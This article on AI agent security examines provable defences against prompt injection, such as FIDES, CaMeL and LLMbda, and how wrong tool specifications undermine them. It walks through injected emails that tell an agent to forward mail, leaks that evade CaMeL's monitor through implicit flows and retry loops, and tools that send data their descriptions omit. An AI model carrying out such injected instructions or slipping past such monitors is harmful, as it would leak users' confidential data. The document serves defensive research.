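# Tool specifications and security policies as the unverified assumptions of AI agent security proofs

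## Agents, tools and what a security proof claims

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's request by calling tools, which are external functions for tasks such as reading a mailbox, searching the web or sending an email. Because agents read text from strangers and can also take actions, anyone who can get text to an agent can try to steer it. Some recent agent designs come with a mathematical proof that such text cannot trigger certain actions, or that confidential data cannot reach certain outputs. These proofs rely on a specification of what each tool reads, writes and sends, and on a policy that decides which tool calls may run. People write both by hand, and if either is wrong, the agent can leak confidential data even though the proof is valid.

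### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent design as a loop. Software around the model sends it the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model either answers the user or names a tool and the arguments to call it with. This request is only text, and the software decides whether to run the call. If the software runs it, it appends the tool's result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

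A tool description gives the model its information about a tool. It consists of the name, the input schema and the prose that the tool's server shows to the model. Many servers offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to agents. A tool description explains how to use a tool, but it is not a formal specification and is not exact enough for a proof.

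Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an office assistant. A user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The assistant calls the mail-reading tool, which adds the emails to the conversation. The model then writes a summary and calls the sending tool. An attacker could have sent one of those emails and included an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction in the same stream of text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction.

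Developers can train a model to resist such instructions or add a filter to detect them. Both lower the attacker's success rate, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a probabilistic check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can use optimisation methods to search for the remaining 1%.

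### Separating control from data

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, instead proposed limiting what each model sees by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans from the user's request and issues the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but cannot call tools. In the mail example, the privileged model plans to fetch the emails into a variable, have the quarantined model summarise that variable, and send the result to the manager. The attacker's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

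This protects the choice of actions, or control flow, but leaves the data exposed. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever the latest email names as project lead. The quarantined model would extract the address from the emails, and an attacker's email could supply a false one. The privileged model's plan would run unchanged, but the summary would go to the attacker.

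CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, therefore adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool, its arguments and their labels, and decides whether to allow the call.

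FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop but hides some tool results from the planning model. When a result is less trustworthy or more confidential than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planner can still query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the reply to, say, yes or no.

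*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) generalises the idea with LLMbda, a small programming language that has operations for prompting a model and for copying or clearing a conversation. A developer can use these operations to build the two-model arrangement or a different one, and the language tracks the origin of every value in either case.

### Labels, policies and the monitor

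All three systems attach labels to data. A confidentiality label marks who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks whether an attacker may have influenced it. Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to":

public ⊑ secret, and trusted ⊑ untrusted.

Public data may go where secret data goes, but not the reverse. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both:

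label(x combined with y) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

One untrusted sentence in a summary thus makes the whole summary untrusted.

Office data often needs a finer confidentiality label than "secret", and FIDES can use a reader set, the list of people allowed to read the data. Here the join is set intersection. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both:

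{Ann, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Fewer readers means a stricter label, so the smaller set stands higher in the order. (The notation varies. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a permission system for tool-using agents, turn the order upside down and call the operation a meet. They also intersect the readers.)

The monitor is an ordinary program outside the model. It tracks the labels and, before each tool call, applies the security policy, the rule that decides from the labels whether the call may run. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One permits a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The other permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient belongs to the data's reader set:

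recipients ⊆ readers.

In the mail example, both policies stop the theft. Once the attacker's email is in the conversation, everything the model writes carries the untrusted label, so the trust rule forbids the forwarding. The other policy forbids it because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the email being forwarded.

In a plain agent loop, however, the trust rule also forbids sending the honest summary, because the model wrote it after reading untrusted mail. FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails in variables, so the decision to send and the manager's address come from the user's request alone and stay trusted. A more lenient policy can then let the body of the message be untrusted. The reader rule, applied literally, can still block the summary. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, so only the attacker and the user may read the attacker's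 email. If the summary draws on that email, the intersection of permitted readers excludes the manager. Nothing leaks, but the user does not get the task done. People who write labels and policies have to make many small choices like these.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The strongest property that these proofs aim at is noninterference: changing the protected inputs makes no difference to what a given observer sees. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states of the agent's data, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they look the same to the observer. Then noninterference is the condition

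d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂).

For confidentiality, the states differ only in secrets and the observer is an outsider. The same condition covers integrity if the states differ only in what the attacker wrote and the observer sees only trusted values. The condition then means that injected text cannot change any value labeled trusted.

Explicit secrecy is weaker. It rules out direct copying of secrets but allows leaks through which action the agent chooses. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, proposed it to make precise what taint tracking achieves, taint tracking being the common technique of following marked data through a program. Take the sequence of steps that a run actually performs, and let g be the combined effect of exactly those steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy is the condition, for the g of every run that starts from d₁, that

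d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Explicit secrecy differs from noninterference in holding the agent's steps fixed. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential salary letter and posts the word "done" in a public channel only if the letter grants a raise. Any message it posts is the same whatever else the letter contains, so no secret text gets out and explicit secrecy holds. But everyone in the channel can work out that there was a raise, so noninterference fails.

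Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property for FIDES on purpose. They argue that noninterference would in practice forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that may read confidential data. They accept that someone who watches the sequence of tool calls can infer a limited amount from it, and they leave side channels such as timing outside the model. (Garby and colleagues at one point credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but elsewhere describe its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy, which matches what Costa and colleagues claim.)

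LLMbda has the stronger property. Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code a model has just written, and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. Model responses are random, so their theorem compares probability distributions over outcomes. It also permits a secret to influence whether a run finishes at all, and a run that a policy check stops counts as unfinished. The allowance has a limit. If μ and ν are the distributions that the observer sees from two indistinguishable starting points, and div is the probability of not finishing, then the statistical distance Δ between them satisfies

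Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If every run finishes, the two distributions are identical. A companion theorem covers endorsement, the deliberate relabelling of untrusted data as trusted. Endorsing a value removes its integrity guarantee but cannot cause secrets to leak.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) have since defined "CaMeL-secure" agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. An agent is CaMeL-secure relative to a security policy S if its tool calls follow a plan fixed by trusted information and S governs every call. They note that with an empty policy, only the first condition remains, and nothing constrains the data that goes into the calls.

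### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems differ in the property they establish, but they share a form:

if the monitor is implemented correctly, the tool specifications are sound and the policy is P, then property Q holds of every run.

A tool specification describes what a tool reads, writes and sends, and how its results are labelled. Both the monitor and the proof use it. A specification is sound if it lists every effect the tool can have. It may also list effects the tool cannot have, though this blocks some harmless calls. The specifications, the monitor and the policy belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proved property to hold in the running system.

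Kravchenko and colleagues set out their trusted base in full. It contains the monitor, the deployment profiles and tool contracts (their name for tool specifications), the outside authorities that may approve an exception, and the procedures that clean or relabel data. It excludes the language model, which is a real achievement because the safety results then hold however badly the model behaves. By contrast, *AgentKernel*, a 2026 proposal for an operating system for agents, keeps two language-model classifiers in its trusted base and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how well they withstand attack.

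Other security proofs depend on the same conditions. *PerMIT* (2026) protects agents' long-term memory with machine-checked theorems, and its trusted base includes the interpreter and the classification of tools as sensitive tools or data tools. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a logic solver that checks every proposed action against safety axioms written by people. Its proof, by induction over the steps of a run, assumes that the translation of each action into logic is faithful. These theorems would still hold for an agent with a misclassified tool or an axiom that omitted the relevant harm.

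A proof of this form can fail to protect anyone because the monitor differs from its formal model. Garby and colleagues, for instance, found information flows that CaMeL's interpreter does not track. Better engineering can close much of this gap. In LLMbda, for example, the theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the language model.

Verifying the monitor does not help when a tool differs from its specification. Suppose the specification of the mail-sending tool lists one effect, delivery to the addresses in the recipient field, but the server behind it also sends a copy to an outside logging company. The monitor allows the call because the manager may read the summary, and the logging company receives it too. The theorem still holds because it covers only tools that behave as specified. Kravchenko and colleagues place "malformed external tool implementations" outside their formal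 scope. Garby and colleagues treat all data sources as part of the program, which they name as a limitation. They rely on the developer to label sources correctly and to keep the checks where data leaves. *AgentKernel* lists validating a tool's declared behaviour against its implementation as an open problem.

The remaining failure arises when every tool matches its specification but the policy doesn't match what people want. A policy that allows untrusted text in the body of a message permits the summary for the manager. It also permits an empty summary, which Costa and colleagues note an attacker's email could cause the quarantined model to produce. A stricter policy that requires trusted arguments would block both the empty summary and the legitimate one.

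Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the right policy is harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary application, because an agent has no fixed program whose needs a developer could work out in advance. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project's tracker. The right policy gives the agent access to that issue and write access to its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may contain untrusted text.

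Auditors of three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and traced them to violated assumptions. Jones (2017) quoted the audit's abstract in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, added a passage that located the bugs in the specifications, in the layer connecting verified code to the rest of the system, and in auxiliary tools. After more than eight months of searching, the auditors had found none in the verified protocols. The audit covered only three systems, none of them agents, but agents depend more heavily than these systems on unverified parts, since nearly everything agents do passes through tools that somebody else wrote.

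## How a proof relies on the tool specification

A mail server that secretly copies messages to a logging company can defeat a security guarantee even though every theorem about the agent remains true. FIDES illustrates this well because its labelling rule, which Costa and colleagues write as a short algorithm, refers explicitly to the tool specification. For each tool, the algorithm uses one set of things the tool may read and another of things it may write, and people have to specify both sets correctly.

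### Tools as functions on a shared datastore

The model behind FIDES puts everything outside the agent into one datastore d, a collection of variables with values. A mailbox, a calendar and a public web page can each be a variable. A tool f takes the datastore and some text arguments, and returns an updated datastore and a result:

f(d, args) = (d′, result).

Reading an email returns text and leaves the datastore unchanged, while sending one changes the variable for the recipient's mailbox. The model treats every side effect as a change to some variable, so it can only represent effects on places that someone has given a variable in the datastore.

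The formal model treats each tool as a fixed function, but a vendor can update a server at any time. In the formal model, only tool calls change the datastore, but new mail can arrive in a real mailbox while the agent is working. Costa and colleagues also assume that the tool descriptions, the user's messages and the language model can be trusted. Their attacker can tamper with the data a tool fetches but not with the tool's description.

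A function τ records the current label of each variable. In practice, FIDES stores the labels in a metadata field that it adds to tool results. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own, in which case a person has to judge whether each field can be trusted. In the simulated bank that Costa and colleagues used for testing, for example, the amount and date of a transaction are trusted while its subject line can be untrusted, presumably because whoever sends the money can write anything there.

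### The labelling rule step by step

Algorithm 4 in the FIDES paper is the agent loop with labels added. In each round the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next action, receives a labelled message. It may respond by querying the language model. The model's reply then gets the join of the labels of everything in the query, because nobody can tell precisely which part of a prompt influenced which part of a reply. The planner may also finish with an answer to the user, which keeps its label. If the planner instead requests a tool call, the monitor does the following:

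1. It applies the security policy to the call, the arguments and their labels. If the policy forbids the call, the run stops.
2. It runs the tool, which produces a new datastore and a result.
3. It computes a new label from three ingredients: the labels of the variables the tool may read, written R(f), the label of the decision to call the tool, and the labels of the arguments:

   ℓ_new = ⊔{τ(x) : x ∈ R(f)} ⊔ ℓ_call ⊔ ⊔{label(a) : a ∈ args}.

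4. It gives ℓ_new to the result and to every variable the tool may write, written W(f). All other variables keep their old labels.

The decision to call a tool has its own label because an attacker can influence what the agent does without supplying any of the data. If an attacker's email led the agent to create a file, the file is untrusted even if its contents came from a trusted source.

The algorithm runs the tool and computes labels from R(f) and W(f), but never compares these sets with what the tool did. It also checks the policy before it includes the labels from R(f) in the calculation, so if a tool reads and sends data in a single call, the check doesn't account for those labels.

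### Where the proof needs the sets

Costa and colleagues state that Algorithm 4 can enforce explicit secrecy, the property that rules out direct copying of secrets. In their appendix, they define the steps of a run and the combined effect g of those steps on the datastore, and they prove a lemma that g turns the starting datastore into the final one. The appendix does not show how explicit secrecy follows from the labelling rule, but the argument is short.

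The proof starts with two datastores, d₁ and d₂, that agree on every public variable, and applies the same tool call to both. Explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed, so the arguments are the same. The goal is to show that any variable x that is public after the call has the same value in both datastores.

Suppose that x is outside W(f). Its label did not change, so x was already public before the call and had the same value in both. It still does if the tool meets this condition:

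**Write condition:** f changes no variable outside W(f).

Suppose instead that x is in W(f). Its label is now ℓ_new, and a join is public only if everything in it is public. So every variable in R(f) was public and had the same value in both datastores. The tool therefore leaves the same value in x both times if it meets this condition:

**Read condition:** the result of f, and the values it leaves in W(f), depend only on R(f) and the arguments.

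Model queries and final answers don't change the datastore, so repeating the argument for each tool call covers the whole run. Together, the two conditions make the specification sound. The proof assumes that the tool's code and every server behind it meet these conditions.

Both sets must cover everything the tool could do, including things it did not do on a particular run. Garby and colleagues showed why with a leak they found in CaMeL. In their example, an injected instruction tries to send an email only if the user's bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version because the decision to send depends on the balance. A rewritten version makes the email depend on a variable called "rich" and uses an intermediate variable to set "rich" to false when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as secret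 and the email goes out. A specification compiled by watching a tool run would have a similar gap, because W(f) would omit any write the tool did not make during those runs.

### A note search with an undeclared read

Suppose a tool called search_notes has the specification R = {local notes} and W = ∅. The local notes are trusted and public. After an update, the tool also searches a cloud notebook, but its specification stays the same. The cloud notes are secret because only the notebook's owner, Ann, may read them, and untrusted because contractors can add notes through a web form.

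Ann asks the agent to search her notes about a negotiation and email the next steps to a colleague. The request is trusted and public, so the call and the search term make no difference to the result's label:

declared label = (trusted, public)

correct label = (trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).

An attacker has used the web form to add a note telling the agent to email Ann's negotiating limit to an outside address. The wrong label disables each of the protections in FIDES:

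| | Declared label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner sees | The full text, including the attacker's note | The name of a variable |
| Trust rule for the email to the attacker | Allows it, because the call and arguments count as trusted | Blocks it, if the planner opened the variable and then wrote the email |
| Reader rule for the same email | Allows it, because everyone may read public data | Blocks it, because only Ann may read the notes |

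The planner sees the text because FIDES hides a result only when its label is stricter than the conversation's label, and here the two are equal. The monitor then runs both policy checks correctly, but on the wrong label. If the agent also saves the search result in a project file, the error spreads, because the file is labeled trusted and public and later runs can copy its contents anywhere.

Explicit secrecy, as the appendix defines it, doesn't cover this leak. The definition treats a tool's result as part of the agent's own state, outside the datastore. When the agent copies text from a result into an email, the text becomes a fixed argument, the same for d₁ and d₂. Read literally, the definition covers only copying inside tools. Labels and policy checks have to prevent copying through the conversation, and they can fail if the specification is wrong.

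### A calendar sync with an undeclared write

An undeclared write breaks explicit secrecy directly. Suppose a calendar tool copies meetings into a local cache, and its specification is R = {calendar} and W = {cache}. The tool also displays the current meeting on a public status page, which the specification omits. Take two datastores that differ only in the secret title of that meeting:

d₁: calendar = "Layoff planning", status page = blank

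d₂: calendar = "Team lunch", status page = blank.

An outsider can see only the status page, so d₁ ≈ d₂. After the same sync call, however, the page is different:

g(d₁): status page = "In a meeting: Layoff planning"

g(d₂): status page = "In a meeting: Team lunch".

So g(d₁) and g(d₂) differ in a public variable, and explicit secrecy fails. The tool violates the write condition, and the proof's first case no longer works for the status page.

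Adding the status page to W(f) would not be enough, because the algorithm would relabel the page as secret only after the call. Relabelling works for a private file, because the monitor can take the new label into account when the agent next reads the file, but anyone can still open the status page in a browser. The policy has to stop the sync before it happens, but the two basic FIDES policies examine only the labels of the call and its arguments. If Ann requests the sync, the call is trusted and no argument is secret, so both policies allow it.

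Kravchenko and colleagues identify the same problem with composite tools, which read and release data in a single call. One of their test tools, share_legal_packet, reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checks only the labels before the call allows the email and records the confidential read afterwards. Their system, APPA, adds the label of what the tool will read before it decides. With stricter labels higher in the order, as in FIDES, the label it checks is

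current label ⊔ declared label of the tool's result.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that some composite tools leak without this step. The step still depends on the declaration. If the specification of share_legal_packet omitted the ledger, the check would use too lenient a label and allow the email. APPA checks the returned data again before adding it to the conversation, but only after the email has been sent.

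### Undeclared sends

Someone has to decide which tools have recipients before the reader rule can protect anything. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues list 27 tools, from sending email to booking hotels, and assign a policy to each. The list omits the tools that fetch Slack channels and hotel reviews, although both appear in their example runs. Leaving such tools unchecked is reasonable if they only read data.

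Suppose, however, that search_notes also sends every search term to an analytics company. The agent has read a confidential letter about a colleague, Dan, and searches Ann's notes for "Dan redundancy terms". If the specification lists no recipients, even a monitor that applied the reader rule to every tool would allow the call, because the empty set is a subset of every set:

∅ ⊆ readers.

If the specification listed the real recipient, the condition would be {analytics company} ⊆ readers, which is false, so the monitor would block the search. In this example, an ordinary request sends the secret out without the attacker doing anything.

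Even an honest tool can have this kind of effect. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search can have publicly visible effects, such as updating a site's visitor statistics. A developer who thinks of search as reading could easily leave such effects out of the specification.

The datastore itself may also be incomplete. If it has no variable for the analytics company's records, then no pair of datastores can exhibit the leak. The theorem would then not cover the leak, even if R(f) and W(f) listed every variable in the model that the tool touches.

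### Why extra entries are safe but costly

If a specification lists a read that the tool never makes, the extra read can only make ℓ_new stricter. Any call that the two basic FIDES policies forbid under one label, they also forbid under a stricter one. The extra read can therefore block a harmless call, but it cannot cause the policies to allow a harmful call they would otherwise forbid.

Extra writes need more care, because Algorithm 4 replaces the old label of each variable in W(f). Suppose a tool may write to a drafts folder that holds secret text. On one run it reads only public data and leaves the folder alone. The algorithm still gives the folder the public label, though the secret is still inside. To avoid this, the specification must also list the folder in R(f), on the grounds that leaving a variable alone makes its new value depend on its old one. Alternatively, the monitor could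 join the old and new labels:

τ′(x) = τ(x) ⊔ ℓ_new for every x in W(f).

Extra entries in either set would then be safe. But a file would stay secret even after the agent had overwritten all of it with public text.

Listing every variable in both sets gives a sound specification even for a completely unknown tool. But if the datastore contained any secret and any untrusted data, one call would make the whole datastore secret and untrusted. The agent could then do little with what it read.

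Costa and colleagues' tests show that broad labels can prevent an agent from completing many tasks. One set-up used the plain agent loop, in which a single untrusted result makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. Under attack, turning on the policy checks cut the share of completed tasks from 67.6% to 9.5% for Slack, from 84.0% to 37.5% for banking, and from 73.5% to 66.4% for travel. FIDES, which hides untrusted results in variables, completed 41.9% of the Slack tasks with its checks on. A single unnecessary read can still make a task fail. In one Slack task, the model asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted.

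These losses give developers a reason to write narrower specifications, which are more likely to omit something. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a simple case of this dilemma. Its system, SAMOS, gives each tool one confidentiality level, high or low, for what it reads and one for what it writes. GitHub's tool for fetching files can open both public and private repositories. A low reading level would leave private files unprotected, while a high one would treat every public file as confidential. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it return a label with each file. Both require changing the tool, which the person deploying the agent may not be able to do.

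### Tools written inside LLMbda

LLMbda avoids separate read and write sets by making the tool part of the program. Every value in the language carries a label, and every step of evaluation passes the labels on. If a developer writes search_notes as an LLMbda function that combines local and cloud notes, the result is automatically labeled untrusted and secret. The developer can't misstate what the function reads, because the interpreter works out the label from the values the function uses. Garby and colleagues' theorem covers every program in the language, including this function.

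Sensitive tools can also contain their own checks. For example, a payment function could first test whether the payee's account number is trusted. The theorem about endorsement implies that such checks, placed in a library of tool functions, soundly enforce the intended policy even if an attacker chooses every untrusted input. Another theorem connects these results to the software that runs. If the interpreter receives model replies sampled at random, its outcomes have exactly the probabilities given by the language's formal definition.

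A real bank runs its own code outside LLMbda, keeps balances in its own database and receives payments from other people. An agent would have to reach it through a function that sends a request and labels the reply. The theorem covers what the program does with the labelled reply, but not whether the label is correct or whether the bank did only what the developer expected. If the reply contains a payment reference written by a stranger, and the function labels the whole reply trusted, the stranger's text can influence the agent's decisions as trusted data. Similarly, a function that sends email cannot control where the mail server passes the message next.

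LLMbda treats a value without a label as trusted and public, so developers have to mark only secret and untrusted data. This keeps programs short, but if a developer forgets a mark, the data is left unprotected and no error is raised. APPA instead treats data from an unlabelled tool as having an unknown label.

Garby and colleagues' analysis of CaMeL describes another leak that occurs where tracking stops. CaMeL's monitor runs inside an interpreter, which runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs. The monitor does not track this loop. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can adapt the program between attempts can recover the entire secret. Repeated requests to a real server could create a similar leak if its error messages depended on confidential data that the program did not label.

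### What five systems assume about tools

Other systems draw the boundary in different places, but they all rely on something being true of the tools.

| System and source | Assumption about tools | What the assumption leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | R(f) and W(f) cover everything a tool may read or write, and tool descriptions are trusted | Undeclared reads, writes and recipients, and malicious descriptions |
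| LLMbda, Garby and colleagues | Data sources are part of the program, and developers label them correctly | The behaviour of real servers that the program contacts |
| APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues | The tool contracts, which belong to the trusted base, are correct | Faulty tool implementations |
| SAMOS, Ntousakis | Tools behave correctly and do not try to leak data, and people label them by hand | Wrong labels and dishonest tools |
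| *AgentKernel* | Checks on system calls can hold a tool to its declared permissions | Differences between declarations and implementations that those checks miss |

The guarantees also differ in strength. LLMbda has a machine-checked proof of noninterference, while Ntousakis tests SAMOS in a case study of one attack on GitHub's MCP server and gives no formal proof. Kravchenko and colleagues describe APPA's guarantee as authorised and audited release, which they distinguish from noninterference for arbitrary agents.

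APPA also relies on tools to report accurately whether they succeeded, because its policies can refer to past events. Suppose a policy allows a refund only if the agent has not already paid one. APPA logs the refund when the payment tool reports success, but not when the call fails or its outcome is unclear. If the bank made the payment but lost its connection before replying, the policy would allow a second refund. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a log with no recorded effect does not rule out an earlier attempt.

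Some proposals would restrict the tool to make the specification true. Ntousakis assumes that tools behave correctly but recognises that some are malicious, and suggests using tools' labels to configure the containers they run in. A tool meant only to add numbers would then have no network access, even if its code requested it. *AgentKernel* proposes comparing permissions with system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It would also monitor any programs a tool starts, so that the tool could not use them to escape its limits.

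Such restrictions can stop a local tool from opening an undeclared file or connection, but they are weaker for remote services. When an agent sends a message through an outside mail server, its machine makes one permitted connection, and nothing on that machine shows whether the server copies the message to someone else.

### The case for conditional proofs

There is a good argument that relying on tool specifications and policies is better than having no monitor. Without a monitor, an agent's security depends on how a language model responds to any text an attacker might write, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model. With a system such as FIDES, the guarantee depends on an ordinary program and some short files about tools. The 27 policy entries for AgentDojo fit on a page. A reviewer can challenge any entry, a correction remains valid if someone replaces the language model, and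 an attacker cannot alter the entries by writing a more persuasive email.

The 2017 audit of verified distributed systems supports this argument, since all the bugs it found were outside the verified protocols. Formal verification seems to have worked for the parts it covered, and it gave reviewers a smaller area to search.

But a specification that is easy to read can be hard to check. The single line R(search_notes) = {local notes} was correct until the tool changed. To discover the mistake, a reviewer would have to examine the tool's current code, its settings and any service it contacts. A company that writes five tools for its own agent can probably do this. Checking is much harder for agents that use other people's servers, and Ntousakis cites a directory with more than 16,000 MCP servers. The argument for conditional proofs is strongest where the people who write the specifications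 also control the tools.

A proof may also encourage operators to take more risk. *AgentKernel* presents stronger enforcement as a reason to give agents broader access to tools. If an operator grants that access based on a wrong specification, the agent may be able to leak more than it could have without the proof.

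## How often tools do something their descriptions leave out

An operator who connects an agent to someone else's server needs a tool specification. The most convenient source is the description that the server shows to the model, but a specification copied from it will have the same omissions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code and judged 1,907 of them (11.2%) inconsistent.

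The figure shows how wrong a formal specification could be if its author trusted the tool's description. It is not an error rate for formal specifications, because developers wrote these descriptions as prose for language models, and a specification's author may read the code or test the tool.

### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a description paired with code. They write Φ for the tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. A tool is inconsistent if

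Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The condition on effects is close to the definition of a sound specification. The description may list effects the code doesn't have, but it may not omit any that the code does have. The condition on functionality is stricter, because it is also violated when the description mentions a feature the code lacks. A missing feature may disappoint the user, but it rarely puts a proof at risk.

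The definition yields seven types, which the researchers illustrate with variations on a tool that searches files by name. The last column of the table shows how the read and write conditions from the FIDES proof apply to each example.

| Type | Example | A specification copied from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | A search of local files also searches cloud storage | Omits a read, and omits a send if the search term goes to the cloud provider |
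| Overclaimed functionality | A search of local and cloud files covers only local files | Lists an extra read, which is safe |
| Misclaimed functionality | A search tool deletes the file | Omits a write |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" stands for a search by name | Is sound only if its author guesses broadly enough |
| Resource overconsumption | The search first indexes the whole disk | Omits the reads and writes needed for the index |
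| State mutation | The search opens the folder to every user of the machine | Omits a write, and the folder's reader set is now wrong |
| Data leakage | The search uploads the search term | Omits a send |

The types of inconsistency don't exactly match what a proof needs. Heavy use of processor time, for instance, counts as an inconsistency but breaks neither condition. One misclaimed tool in the study was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. An agent would get a useless answer from it, though a specification that listed one public web source instead of another might do no harm.

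Overclaiming is more serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. The description of one trading tool mentioned a confirmation prompt that required the user's approval, but the code submitted the order directly. A policy writer who relied on that description could allow orders that nobody had approved. Another tool was supposed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues classified it as both overclaiming and data leakage.

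Some real tools also read data that their descriptions don't mention, as in the search_notes example. One tool was described as only echoing a message, but its reply also contained a secret key from the machine's settings.

### How DCIChecker reads a tool

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to make the comparison. It finds tools by looking for four common ways of registering them in Python code. For each tool, it collects the main function and the project's own helper functions, following calls through three layers. It also lists calls that may have side effects, along with any arguments fixed in the code. Of the 7,562 calls it listed, 3,606 used the network and 2,653 read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

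The limit of three layers seems reasonable for a project's own code, since only 4.7% of further calls at the limit led to more functions in the same project. But 43.3% led to outside libraries, which DCIChecker does not follow. DCIChecker also treats some library calls that read files as harmless and does not expand them. That makes sense in a search for damage, but a specification must list reads too. The language model can still notice such a call in the tool's source, but it would have to report the call as undeclared functionality because none of the side-effect types covers a read by itself.

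DCIChecker next gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate queries, one asking whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. Both prompts include the seven types of inconsistency and require the model to justify its answer. If the two answers have the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, even only in the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker sends the model both justifications in a third query to get a final decision.

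DCIChecker asks about both consistency and inconsistency because models tend to go along with a question's wording. On a sample of 400 tools that people had checked, the question about consistency caught only 93 of 197 inconsistent tools. The question about inconsistency caught all 197 but also flagged 53 sound descriptions. With a third query added, DCIChecker caught 192 and raised 8 false alarms. The first two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so the third query settled more than a third of the cases.

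Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had earlier studied misleading descriptions in *Don't believe everything you read*, using MCPDiff, a program that uses four levels to grade how well a tool's description matches its code. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from the published method, and their version caught 90 of the same 197 tools. The comparison favours DCIChecker because 192 of those tools were included in the sample on the basis of its own verdicts.

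A fairer test used 280 tools into which the researchers had introduced an inconsistency, 40 of each type. MCPDiff, the older program, caught 112, and DCIChecker caught 263. MCPDiff did better on the types most dangerous to a proof than it did overall. It caught 38 of 40 data leaks and 26 of 40 undeclared changes of state, while DCIChecker caught 40 and 39. MCPDiff did worst on resource use and ambiguity. A language model drafted the altered tools and a person chose among the drafts, so the inconsistencies may be easier to spot than those in ordinary code.

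### How many tools would break a proof

The collection contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. DCIChecker audited 17,030 of them, because the other 2,170 had no description at all. The 1,907 inconsistent tools make up 11.2% of the audited tools and 9.93% of the whole collection. They came from 775 servers, so 35% of servers had at least one. An agent connected to three servers drawn at random from the collection would have about a 73% chance of having access to at least one inconsistent tool.

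Most of these inconsistencies concern functionality, and overclaiming alone accounts for 35.4%. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of those audited. That 2.8% is probably the best single estimate of the share of tools that would invalidate a proof, but it includes tools that merely use too much computing power and leaves out undeclared functionality, such as the extra search of cloud storage. It can also miss side effects, because the audit counts each tool only under its main type, and five of the eight cases the researchers describe in detail combine a functional mismatch with a side effect.

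Counting every inconsistent tool except the overclaimed ones gives about 1,232, or 7.2%. This figure is too high if many of the ambiguous and misclaimed tools are harmless, and it leaves out cases like the PDF converter if they were classified mainly as overclaimed. The data seem to support a range of roughly 3% to 7%, though neither end is a strict bound.

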